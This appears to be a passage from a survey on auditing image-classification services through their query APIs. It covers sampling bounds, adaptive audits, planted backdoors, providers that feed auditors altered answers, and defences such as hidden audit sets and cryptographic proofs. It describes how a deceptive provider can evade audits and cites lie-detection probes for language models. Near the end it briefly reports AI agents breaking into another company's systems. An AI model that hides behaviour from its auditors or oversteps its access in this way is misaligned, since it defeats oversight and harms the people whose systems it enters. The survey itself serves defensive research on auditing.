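The queries for the first row would cost only about $394. Finding the photographs is harder. An auditor who collected bird photographs in the same mix as the Waterbirds training set would need about 33,000 to get 385 waterbirds against land backgrounds. CelebA's 40 attributes make about 1.1 trillion combinations, and its 202,599 images cover almost none of them. An auditor can generate images for the missing combinations, though generators bring side effects, or test fewer combinations and make no claim about the rest.

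### Very small violations

Some audits test only whether a dependence exists, such as whether changing the background ever changes the label. The simplest method is to send random counterfactual pairs until the service gives different answers to the two images in a pair. If the share s of pairs that get different answers (the feature sensitivity) is greater than ε, the auditor needs about (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) pairs to find one with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 300 pairs.

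Yadav and colleagues point out that a finite budget gives no guarantee when s is above zero but no greater than ε. If the background changes the label in one pair in a million, an auditor who sends 300 pairs will almost certainly see no change and report no dependence. A smaller ε narrows the undetectable range but never eliminates it.

Explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Yadav and colleagues tested decision trees, which apply a series of simple tests to the input to reach an answer. For one tree with 552 nodes, trained on income data, random testing took 299 queries on average to expose a dependence on gender, and their method took 9. But their method received the path through the tree along with every label, and an inference API does not return such explanations.

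### Choosing the next image from earlier answers

An auditor who gets no explanations can still use earlier answers to choose the next query. Suppose the auditor knows that a bird classifier returns "waterbird" whenever water fills more than a certain share of the picture, but doesn't know that threshold. The classifier's answer to a picture that is half water rules out half of the possible thresholds. If each new picture tests the midpoint of the remaining range, ten queries locate the threshold to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The auditor can then work out the classifier's answer to almost any photograph without sending it.

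The assumption about how the classifier works reduces the number of queries needed. If the classifier also responds to beaks, many of the calculated answers will be wrong, and the ten queries may not reveal the errors.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) develops this approach for the difference in how often two groups receive a given answer, such as how much more often a service labels men "executive" than women. Estimating this difference to within ε from a random sample takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many queries. The paper's adaptive algorithm is given the distribution of inputs in each group and a class of models that contains the service's model. After each answer, it discards the models that would have answered differently. It stops when the group differences of the remaining models span no more than 2ε and reports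 the midpoint of that range.

Let V be the set of models that remain at some stage, and V(x, y) the models in V that give answer y to image x. Yan and Zhang define the number of queries still needed as

Cost(V) = 0 if the group differences in V span at most 2ε, and otherwise

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V(x, y)).

The auditor picks the image x that leaves the fewest queries still needed after the worst-case answer y. Cost(H) is also a lower bound for any auditor that makes no random choices. If such an auditor sends fewer than Cost(H) queries, it will miss the true difference by more than ε for at least one model in H.

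An auditor who chooses photographs at random can beat this bound. Suppose a group consists of 10,000 photographs, and H contains every possible way of labelling them. A random sample of 24 estimates the group's rate of "waterbird" labels to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence. An auditor who chooses photographs by a fixed rule could send 5,000 and get "landbird" every time. The service could label the other 5,000 all "landbird" or all "waterbird", so the true rate could be 0% or 50%, and any estimate is at least 25 points off for one of the two.

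After an audit that uses a small random sample, the company can still switch to a model that gives the same answers on the audited images but very different answers elsewhere. The adaptive method limits the effect of such a switch on the group difference, because this difference is nearly the same for all models in H that match the audit's answers.

For auditors that may choose at random, the lower bound depends on the VC dimension of H, written d. It is the largest number of images for which H contains a model for every possible assignment of two labels. Yan and Zhang prove that for ε of at most 1/40 and d of at least 1,600, an auditor needs at least

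c · min(d, 1/ε²)

queries, where c is a constant. With fewer, there is some model in H and some mix of images for which the estimate is off by more than ε with a probability above 1/8.

If d is much larger than 1/ε², this bound matches the number of queries random sampling needs, up to a constant factor, so choosing images carefully helps little in the worst case. Image networks usually meet this condition. A network with millions of weights can fit almost any labelling of thousands of photographs, while 1/ε² is only 1,600 for an error of 2.5 percentage points. Even for a linear classifier that works directly on the 150,528 values of a picture, 1/ε² exceeds d only for errors below about a quarter of a percentage point.

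A simpler strategy, which needs no class H, is to send more of the images that are likely to score near the boundary between two labels, where errors are more common. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which covers adaptive audits of language models, warns that such sampling can concentrate on narrow regions and bias the result. Suppose 10% of images lie near the boundary and 20% of those fail, compared with 1% of the rest, so the true failure rate is 2.9%. If the auditor takes half of the queries from near the boundary, 10.5% of the answers will be wrong. Weighting the two failure rates by each group's true share of images gives 2.9% again, but the auditor has to know those shares.

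### Adaptive audits of several groups

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) extended adaptive auditing from two groups to k groups. Each query combines one item from every group. The answer gives only the differences between the model's outputs, for example that it approved the person from the first group and rejected the person from the second. The auditor learns a function that predicts these comparisons, and queries only combinations on which the remaining candidate functions disagree. An outsider could imitate such a query through an ordinary API by sending k images and comparing the answers, at k times the price.

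For a small, fixed chance of error, the number of queries has to be at least proportional to

max{DSₖ, min(sₖ, 1/ε)}.

Here ε is the share of combinations on which the learned function may be wrong. The multi-star number sₖ is the largest number of combinations for which the class contains a base function and, for each combination, another function that differs from the base only there. An auditor can detect such a difference only by querying that exact combination, though if the combination is rare enough, missing the difference may still keep the error within ε. The Daniely–Shwartz dimension DSₖ is the largest number of combinations on which the class can produce a finite set of answer patterns such that, for any pattern in the set and any one combination, the set contains another pattern that differs only there.

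This bound applies to learning the comparison function. Ajarra and Basu note that two functions can disagree on many combinations and still imply the same gaps between groups, so an auditor who wants only the gaps may need fewer queries.

The experiments mainly used tables of criminal-justice, credit and student data. After 1,000 queries, the method was generally more accurate than estimating each group's rate directly. An auditor that tried to reconstruct the whole model sometimes had almost no error, but it chose from a finite list of candidates that included the right one. Nobody outside the company has such a list for a commercial image network.

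### Hidden behaviour and ordinary flaws

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a classifier can have hidden behaviour that no efficient querying can detect, and that for some families of models even inspecting the weights does not reveal it.

This result is compatible with the 3/n bound because the affected inputs make up a tiny share of ordinary data. Ten thousand answers without a failure on random photographs are still good evidence that the service rarely fails on similar photographs, but they are not evidence about how it handles images that someone has prepared to trigger the hidden behaviour.

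Under a worst-case theorem, some model in a class will defeat the auditor, but a typical one may not. Unintended flaws often come from patterns in the training data and affect many images with something in common. The ordinary Waterbirds classifier misclassified 40% of waterbirds over land, so ten random photographs from that group would expose at least one failure more than 99% of the time. An auditor who had never thought of backgrounds and drew photographs in the same mix as the training set would need about 640 for a 95% chance of seeing one of these failures.

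Random testing also exposed a dependence on the chosen feature in the ten decision trees that Yadav and colleagues trained on ordinary data. It took an average of 9 to 905 queries, depending on the tree, and the largest tree, with 4,196 nodes, needed the fewest.

The theorems matter more when an auditor wants to claim that a flaw is absent. Ordinary classifiers commonly have adversarial examples, images with slight alterations that change the model's label, even though nobody planted this weakness. Random photographs hardly ever include one. The zero-failure bound is the same for accidental and deliberate flaws, since a service that fails on 0.03% of images has the same chance of passing either way.

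To claim more than the bound allows, an auditor has to assume something about the model, for example that it treats similar-looking photographs alike. This assumption is often reasonable for a model trained in the usual way, but much less so if the provider has a reason to hide a flaw.

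## Checking that the audited model is the one users get

An audit records the answers a service gave the auditor on certain days. Users may get different answers later because the provider has updated the model. A provider that recognises an audit may also give the auditor different answers from those it gives users at the time.

### Updates without notice

For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same images, recordings and texts to commercial services two or three times between 2020 and 2022, about a year or more apart, and collected 1,761,417 answers. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. Google's updated image tagger was 1% worse on one collection of photographs and 3.7% better on another.

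Services that recognise emotions in faces changed much less, but about 3% of Microsoft's labels for 15,339 faces still differed between tests. Its accuracy stayed almost the same, so an auditor who compared only error rates would have missed about 460 changed labels.

Confidence scores can also change even if the labels stay the same. The average confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7% on one dataset in a year, while its accuracy fell by 1.5%. A similar shift in an image tagger would push many labels over a fixed confidence threshold. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between groups. Google's speech service became more accurate on the same dataset, but its bias against non-native accents grew.

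An earlier study, *Did the Model Change?* (2021), found significant changes in 12 of 36 cases. These figures are all several years old, and nobody seems to have published comparable ones for newer image services.

### Version pinning and repeated audits

Some providers let customers choose a model version, as AWS does for custom classifiers. An auditor can then pin a version, which means requesting the same one even after newer ones appear. Pinning ties a result to a named version, but the auditor has to trust that the name still refers to the same software. The provider might change the cropping or filters around a model without changing its version number, and it can retire old versions. Users on the default version may also get a different model from the one the auditor pinned.

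Without pinning, the auditor has to repeat the audit, which requires saving every image file with its answer, scores, settings and date. In the years Chen and colleagues covered, Google charged $15 per 10,000 images and Microsoft charged $10, so repeating a 10,000-image audit every month would cost at most $180 a year. Some of the images should be new each time, in case the provider has improved the service only on the old ones.

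### Comparing two sets of answers

If a service always gives the same answer to the same file, a single changed answer proves that something between the upload and the answer has changed. An update that changes 3% of labels, as one to Microsoft's emotion service did, has a 95% chance of changing at least one label in 100 randomly chosen images. If no label changes in 10,000 images, then by the zero-failure bound the update probably changes the labels of less than 0.03% of similar images.

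To find out whether accuracy changed, the auditor counts the labels that the update corrected (b) and those that it made wrong (c). McNemar's test divides the difference between them by its standard deviation if accuracy has not really changed:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Suppose an update corrects 130 labels and makes 170 others wrong. Then z is about −2.3, beyond the usual cut-off of −1.96, so accuracy has probably fallen.

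Chat models often give different answers to the same picture, so one changed answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The auditor can send each picture five times in January and five times in June, calculate how much the share of "waterbird" answers changed for each picture, and add up the sizes of those changes. If the model is the same, the dates don't affect the answers. The auditor therefore shuffles the dates within each picture's ten answers 999 times and recalculates the total each time. If the real total is larger than all 999 shuffled ones, the chance of such a result without any change in the model is 1 in 1,000. This permutation test assumes that repeated answers to a picture are independent.

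Auditors who run such tests regularly need a stricter significance threshold for each one. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the threshold by 12, to about 0.42% per test, keeps that chance below 5%.

An auditor may also want to know which labels an update affected. *Did the Model Change?* introduces MASA, a method for estimating changes in a service's confusion matrix. This table shows how often the service gives each possible label to images of each true class. MASA chooses its samples adaptively and needs up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling.

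All these tests compare answers, so none of them can detect a replacement network that gives the same ones.

### Why one source of answers is not enough

A repeated audit can detect an update only if the auditor gets the same answers as users. Around the 2024 European elections, researchers found considerable differences between the data from TikTok's official API and what the public could see on the platform. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues cite this case in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, a later revision of a 2023 preprint. Such discrepancies can be mistakes, but a company that faces penalties has a reason to look better to its auditor than to its users.

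Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor with a single source of answers cannot detect that users get a different model if the answers pass the audit and are consistent with one another. Suppose company A's bird classifier often fails on waterbirds over land, but its auditor receives the answers that a better classifier would give. Company B gives that better classifier to everyone. If the auditor sends both companies the same images, it gets the same answers, so whatever rule it uses, it cannot accuse A without also accusing B. More queries don't help, because the two sets of answers stay identical.

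The proof also covers audits that no set of answers could pass. Such an audit would fail every company, including honest ones with good models, so it could not identify the dishonest ones.

The result follows from the same reasoning as Yadav and colleagues' condition for a testable property. Whether a company is honest with its auditor depends on what it tells users, which the auditor can't learn from the answers it receives. A defence therefore has to give the auditor other information or limit what the company can do.

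### A second source of answers

The most direct check is to compare the audit's answers with those that users received. The auditor could send some of the same photographs through the public API under an ordinary customer account, or ask users to share their results. If the files and settings are identical and the service always gives the same answer to the same input, one mismatch shows that the audited system differs from the public one.

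Often the two sources don't match exactly. A phone app may compress a photograph before sending it, for example, and this alone can change the label. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore estimate how often an honest provider's answers would appear to disagree. If a share p of honest answers match and the provider has altered a share γ of its answers, the expected share of mismatches is

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p).

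They tested the method on a simulated service that predicts people's incomes from census data, not on images. The service predicted a high income for women only 24% as often as for men, while the audit required at least 80%. The second source did not record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names, with 94.2% accuracy. At that accuracy, an honest provider would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons on average, and more than 12 only about 3% of the time.

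In the simulation, an auditor with one source cleared the provider once it had altered 32% of the relevant answers. The paper reports that a two-source audit then had a 70% chance of detecting the alterations, but its detection formula predicts about 43 mismatches and almost certain detection. The difference may arise because the simulation altered only some women's answers, whereas the formula applies the 32% to every comparison. The 32% comes from the simulation because the paper's separate formula for how many altered answers a single-source audit can miss, as printed, always gives a negative number at the 80% standard.

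The method works only if the provider cannot identify the auditor's queries in the second source. The auditor also has to measure the normal rate of mismatches independently. If the provider supplies that rate, it can claim one high enough to explain the altered answers.

### Prior knowledge of plausible answers

An auditor who doesn't have the answers users receive may still know roughly what a good model would say. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor holds a private set of labelled examples and treats a service as suspicious if it gets too many of them wrong. The idea is that answers altered to hide a gap between groups will often also be less accurate.

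The paper proves that this check fails if the provider knows the auditor's examples and the limit on errors. As long as some set of answers is both plausible and free of the gap, the provider can return those answers. Public benchmarks such as CelebA are therefore a poor choice of examples.

With private examples, the chance of detection depends on two distances: δ, from the auditor's labels to the nearest set of answers with no gap, and τ, the greatest distance that still counts as plausible. If the labels show no gap, δ is zero and the method cannot detect anything. If δ equals τ, detection is certain. The formula for cases in between assumes that every plausible model is equally likely, which is unlikely to hold for models companies train.

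This is one of the few defences that researchers have tested on images. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained small networks on CelebA to predict attributes such as smiling, and measured the largest gap between men and women that a provider could hide from the auditor. They did the same with employment data. The largest hidden gap was 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the task.

For smiling, the gap a provider could hide shrank to zero as the number of audit images grew towards 5,000. For the other CelebA attribute in that test, and for employment, the provider could still hide some of the gap however many examples the auditor used. The researchers explain that smiling is easier to predict, so the auditor can set a tighter limit on errors. If, for example, the auditor allows an error rate of 15% and the real model is wrong 10% of the time, the provider can alter another 5% of its answers,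 enough to change the gap between two equally large groups by 10 percentage points.

### Hiding which images count

A provider that knows the audit set may need to alter very few answers to pass. If the audit tolerates a gap of ε between two groups, hiding a gap of d requires altering at least (d − ε) times the number of images in the smaller group. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the example of an audit with 400 queries split equally between two groups. If the gap exceeds the tolerance by one percentage point, the provider needs to alter only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

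The auditor can include check images whose true answers from the service are already known. If at least one of these comes back altered, the auditor has detected the manipulation. The paper gives the chance of this as

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ,

where

- n is the number of images in the audit set,
- m is the number of those images whose answers the provider alters,
- k is the number of check images in the audit set, and
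- q is the probability that the provider cannot tell a check image from the others.

With n = 400, m = 2, k = 100 and q = 1, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. If q is 0.8, it falls to about 33%.

The formula treats each check as an independent draw. If the 100 check images are all different, the chance that they include at least one of the two altered images is slightly higher, about 44%. Even then, the auditor would need known answers for 311 of the 400 images to have a 95% chance of detection.

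Godinot and colleagues propose to make alterations riskier by hiding the audit set inside a larger collection. The auditor and the provider agree on the collection, and the provider labels all of it. The provider then sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from all the answers, which lets the auditor detect any later change to them. The auditor randomly picks some of the images and retrieves only their answers, without revealing which images it picked.

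To retrieve an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list that marks the wanted answer with a 1 and every other answer with a 0. The provider multiplies this list by its table of answers without being able to read the list, and the auditor decrypts the result. Retrieving an answer from a 128-mebibyte table took about 28 milliseconds. Because the table contains answers rather than inputs, the method should work equally well for photographs, but the experiments used credit records, criminal-justice records and social media posts.

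The table shows the calculated chance of detecting a provider that hides unfairness, with 50 check items and q = 0.8.

| Data and groups compared | Provider knows the audit set | Audit set hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice, race | 68% | 90% |
| Criminal justice, gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit, gender | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Much of this improvement comes from assuming that a provider that doesn't know the audit set will hide the whole gap. A provider that knows the set hides only half, which is just enough to pass. If it doesn't know the set, hiding half would leave it with a roughly even chance of failing on a random sample. Hiding the whole gap means altering twice the share of answers. But a provider willing to risk failing could still hide only half, and the check items would be no more likely to expose it than before.

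The method also depends on the check items. The provider knows the whole collection and could alter its answers across all of it, so the auditor still needs to know what users receive. The paper suggests getting the check answers from the public API or from paid online workers. Workers can supply correct labels, but even an honest model makes mistakes, so its answers may differ from theirs. The public API is a better source only if the provider treats the auditor's queries there like any others.

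### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can also keep its weights secret and still prove which model produced an answer. It first publishes a digest of the weights, which commits it to one model. With each answer, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produced this answer from this image and reveals nothing else about the weights. If auditors and users check their proofs against the same digest, they know that their answers came from the same model.

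A cryptographic proof that the provider ran the audited model gives a stronger guarantee than any comparison of answers, since it would also detect a replacement network that gave the same answers. The guarantee rests on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers only the steps included in the proof. If the provider crops photographs before the proven calculation or filters labels after it, users' results could still differ from the auditor's. The proof also does not show that the model is accurate or fair.

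Godinot and colleagues cite schemes for proving that a company trained decision trees fairly, for auditing a model without seeing it or its data, and for certifying fairness on the data a service receives in use. They report no test results for these schemes, but note that they need the provider's cooperation and can require a lot of computation. Another option is to run the model on secure hardware that confirms which software is running, but then everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

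### Changes after the audit

Even if the auditor and users get the same answers on the day of the audit, the provider can change the model the next day. The saved answers remain evidence of how the service behaved at the time, including any errors the provider later corrects, such as labelling a gull over a forest "landbird". But a low error rate in the audit is weak evidence about a later version unless something limits how much the model can change.

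Some researchers assume that the provider must keep giving the same answers to the audited images, because the auditor can send them again. This requirement restricts a simple model much more than a flexible one. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a provider's models can fit any set of labels, no way of choosing the audit images limits later changes better than random sampling. With such models, the answer to one image does not restrict the answer to any other.

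Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how large the group gap could become. Let N be the number of images whose labels the provider could change to widen the gap, B the number of audited images and s the size of the larger group. In the worst case, the gap can grow by at least

(N − B) / s.

Suppose a service labels 40% of 5,000 men and 30% of 5,000 women "executive". Adding the label to any of the other 3,000 men or removing it from any of the 1,500 women who have it would widen the gap, so N is 4,500. Even if the auditor chooses the best 1,000 images to audit, the gap can grow by 70 percentage points, from 10 to 80.

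A few dozen new portraits would expose a gap that large, so the bound is a good reason to repeat audits with new images but doesn't predict what updates will do. In experiments on student, credit and criminal-justice records, Verma and colleagues restricted the provider to ordinary types of model, which kept the increases below the worst case. Auditing more records reduced the possible increase but never eliminated it.

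A cooperative provider can also announce an update in advance. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers a provider that tells the auditor which type of model it plans to use next. The auditor looks for models of that type with nearly the same group gap as the current one, and the provider can switch to any of these without changing the audited result. The auditor needs more labelled examples when models of the new type can treat the two groups in a wider variety of ways.

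In tests with 1,000 records, estimates of the gap were off by 2.3 percentage points for criminal-justice data and 0.8 for student data. The new models were random forests (collections of decision trees) and small neural networks. Large image networks can treat groups in far more ways, so the same guarantee would require many more examples. The auditor would also need evidence, such as a digest of the model's weights, that the provider had deployed an approved model.

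## What further access adds and who can obtain it

To learn why a model fails, or whether the provider has altered its answers, an auditor needs access to more than the answers. Researchers disagree about how useful an audit is without that access. Recent experiments have measured what it adds for a few tasks, and European law gives some of it to public authorities.

### The case that queries are not enough

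Casper and colleagues begin by noting that there are too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. An auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and a poor guess can hide a problem or suggest one that isn't there. The table lists their main arguments and the kind of model the evidence comes from.

| Argument | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Gradients find inputs that fool a model more effectively than unguided search | Mainly vision models |
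| Attacks on internal activations expose failures that are hard to reach through inputs | Both, but the link to ordinary robustness comes from vision models |
| Internal features show which concepts a model represents | Both, including work on fairness in image classifiers |
| Explanations that rely on outputs alone are often misleading | General methods, and language models' accounts of themselves |
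| The auditor's choice of test can create a false impression | General argument, with an example from language models |
| Further training can bring back abilities that developers tried to remove | Language models |
| Auditors cannot study components separately or trace a fault to its source | General argument |

For image classifiers, the best-supported argument for further access is that it lets an auditor compute gradients. An outsider must either estimate them from many queries or prepare an altered image on an open model and try it on the target. An outsider could still have sent any image that an auditor finds with gradients, so for this purpose the weights mainly make the search more efficient and thorough.

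The argument about further training applies less directly to vision models, because a bird classifier, for example, has no hidden ability to write harmful text. But a service that no longer returns gender labels may still distinguish men from women internally, and an auditor with the weights could check whether it does.

Casper and colleagues also write that black-box methods can only show that failures exist. The zero-failure bound does, however, limit how common failures can be. They argue that internals can provide better evidence of absence, using the example of a language model that might pander to its users' political views. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes conservative from liberal users, the model is unlikely to treat them differently. Similarly, if nobody could tell forest from ocean using a hidden layer of the bird classifier, that would be good evidence against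 a background shortcut, though a better decoder might still tell them apart. A full account of a network's computation would be stronger evidence, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that scaling such analysis beyond simple tasks is an open problem.

### The case for queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur compare access to the finished model with access to its training data, its training procedure, or its design without the weights. Each of these three can reveal a problem. For example, around 2017, Facebook's ranking objective gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the objective might have questioned it earlier. Unlike queries, though, none of the three shows how the released model behaves, because the same data, procedure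 or design can produce models that behave very differently.

Queries also expose few trade secrets, and they let an auditor run the same test on models with different designs and try situations that haven't yet arisen. Cen and Alur add that a model's answers in an audit are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. That holds only if the provider treats the auditor like any other customer, and Cen and Alur list manipulation among the questions for future work.

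New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The law concerns rates, such as the share of applicants that a tool selects from each group, so an auditor with suitable test data may need only query access.

How much evidence an audit needs depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a rule allows a gap of 5 percentage points, and an audit measures 4 points with a 95% interval from 1 to 7. If the law presumes that the provider complies, this result does not establish a violation, and the provider has little reason to supply information that might narrow the interval. If the law presumes a violation, the same result is not enough to prove compliance, so the provider has a reason to supply that information.

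Both papers accept that queries cannot show why a developer made its decisions and that they give little guidance on how to repair a model. Cen and Alur want a minimum that regulators can apply cheaply to many systems, while Casper and colleagues want audits that find rare failures and their causes. Queries directly measure a performance gap between groups in ordinary photographs, but they may never trigger a backdoor.

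### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits to measure these trade-offs. They trained small networks, called probes, to do the auditor's work, and varied how much of the target model each probe could see, how many queries it received and how large it was.

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, while access to internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is a property of the outputs.

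The second task was to detect a provider that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The provider used a similar input with the opposite label and about the same confidence. The researchers measured how often a probe gave a manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than an honest one, where 0.50 is guessing. Probes given only labels stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. This fits the proof by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues that an auditor with a single source of answers cannot expose consistent deception. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

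The simulated provider returned the real activations for the substitute input. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking activations at several layers would be harder for a provider than changing a label, but they did not test a provider that tried to fake them.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers scored 0.90 on the same measure. Probes with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. On kinds of lie absent from their training, even probes with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67.

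None of these experiments used images, and the small classifiers took only five numbers as input. The experiments support the general point that the value of access depends on the question, and so does the clinical study in which the weights added little to descriptions of small networks. But the experiments do not show how much the weights would help an auditor find an unknown shortcut in a large image network.

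### Graffiti behind "freight car"

Two methods from 2026 search for such shortcuts inside vision models. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the computation in a vision transformer. The transcoder represents the computation at each layer with a small number of active features from a dictionary of 6,144. People can name many of these features, such as "wheels" or "windows", by looking at the images that activate them most. The transcoder's weights show how strongly a feature in one layer feeds a feature in a later one. The researchers call this network of features a concept circuit.

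To look for shortcuts, software picks the feature that most influences a class's score, then searches for earlier features that contribute strongly to it but are seldom active in photographs of that class. The researchers regard strong contributors that are active in most of those photographs as legitimate cues. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the search found graffiti as a shortcut for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird".

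Both examples match shortcuts from an earlier study, but two successes do not show how often the search flags a harmless feature. False alarms could be common. Chen, Li and Peng warn that unrelated features can have a large weight between them even if they are rarely active together, which is close to the pattern the search looks for.

Another of their experiments supports the circuits more generally. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the activations of the ten most strongly connected features with average values, and the transformer's accuracy fell from 70% to 44%. When they did the same to random features, it fell only to 66%.

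An outsider could not run this search but could confirm what it found. The earlier study, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), also started from a network's internal features. It showed that a harmful feature alone was enough to trigger the label, and provided a set of images, Spurious ImageNet, for testing any ImageNet classifier this way. An auditor could send 100 photographs of walls with graffiti and 100 of plain walls, none with a train, and count how many of each receive the label "freight car".

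The auditor might also have found graffiti through queries in the first place. A short prompt can describe it, so a search such as UNBOX could try it, and slice discovery could find it if enough pictures of graffiti appeared among the errors. With the weights, discovery depends less on what a language model proposes or which photographs the auditor has collected.

### Gradients from misclassified birds

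The other method, from *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026), starts from a model's mistakes. It needs images with correct class labels, but no labels for backgrounds or any other suspected shortcut. For each class, it cuts patches from the images that the model assigns to that class and breaks down their activations into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts. For each misclassified image, it then uses the gradient to find a change in the activations that would make the correct answer more likely.

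Suppose one of the concepts for "landbird" responds to bamboo. The correction often adds this concept for a landbird over water, which lacks it, and often removes it for a waterbird in front of bamboo, which has it. If the correction adds the concept for 60% of the missed landbirds and removes it for 80% of the waterbirds labelled "landbird", the concept's bias score is the average, 0.70. The researchers treat a score above 0.55 as a sign of a shortcut.

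On Waterbirds, the image patches that most activated such concepts were on average more than 80% background. Suppressing these concepts while the model ran raised accuracy in the worst group from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. However, the researchers chose the threshold and other settings on data whose shortcuts they already knew, so the method may work less well when the shortcut is unknown.

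With the same settings, accuracy in the worst group on CelebA's hair-colour task rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random suppression gave 45.4% with a standard error of about 18 points, so the comparison is weak evidence that the choice of concepts mattered.

The concepts that the method flagged on CelebA corresponded only loosely to gender. The one that Vitry and colleagues show as an example seems to respond to the shape and length of hair. An auditor who compared error rates for men and women would have found the gap but could have missed this explanation. An auditor who already suspects hair length can test it by querying the model with images edited to lengthen the hair without changing its colour. But an outsider cannot suppress a concept inside the model and see whether the errors disappear.

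Chen, Li and Peng made a similar repair to a bird classifier built on CLIP. Accuracy for waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. Unlike Vitry and colleagues, they had to know which training images showed water and which showed land.

### Matching the access to the question

The freight-car example raises several questions, and each needs a different kind of access.

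| Question | Access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does graffiti without a train produce the label "freight car"? | Queries |
| Which internal features carry the effect, and does suppressing them reduce errors? | Weights and activations |
| Did unusually many freight cars in the training photographs have graffiti? | Training data |
| Did the developers know about the problem, and what did they do? | Internal test results and records |

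Anyone can investigate the third question for ImageNet because its photographs are public, but for a commercial service the auditor needs the provider's data. To show that the photographs of freight cars with graffiti caused the shortcut, someone would still have to retrain the model without them, or with more photographs of freight cars without graffiti.

Some problems lie in the training data itself. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, in widely used training datasets. An auditor who sees only a classifier's labels for birds or freight cars can't tell whether it was trained on such images, and access to its weights would hardly help.

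### Research APIs and supervised visits

An auditor may be able to use a model's weights without having a copy of them. With de facto white-box access, the auditor runs procedures on the model through a research API while the model stays on the provider's servers. Some commercial services already allow part of this. For instance, OpenAI let customers fine-tune its GPT-3.5 language model without downloading it.

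In a more flexible design, auditors write their analysis using a mock model and mock data, and the provider then runs it on the real ones. An auditor could develop the gradient method on an open bird classifier and have the provider return only the bias scores and example patches. The auditor would still need evidence that the provider had run the analysis on the right model.

Research APIs can reveal a model's weights even without reporting them directly. If a unit's activation is 0.5 and the API reports that it contributes 0.1 to a unit in the next layer, the weight between them must be 0.2. With enough of these contributions, an auditor could reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting a provider object to a particular request and have someone else decide whether to allow it.

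Auditors can also work on the provider's premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors accept confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. On-site access is more flexible than an API and makes it harder to copy the model, but the provider may control what auditors see.

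Goyal and colleagues describe a recent case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, investigated. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so for that model they lacked even the access that Cen and Alur regard as the minimum.

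### What an independent auditor may do

Most outside auditors have no such arrangement and use an ordinary customer account, which binds them to the provider's terms. Contracts for AI services commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. A broadly worded clause could cover a surrogate model that an auditor trains for a single investigation, even though that model doesn't compete with anything. Terms may also restrict automated queries, the publication of test results or the use of photographs of people who have not consented. Because terms change, an auditor should save the version in force during the test.

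In 2022 Microsoft also began requiring customers to apply for access to its face-recognition service and describe their intended use. An auditor who applies honestly reveals who they are, which makes it easier for the provider to treat the audit's queries differently.

Legal protection for good-faith research is limited. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a test of error rates by skin type. It also doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI evaluation, in which companies would promise not to do either to researchers who follow agreed rules.

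### What European authorities can demand

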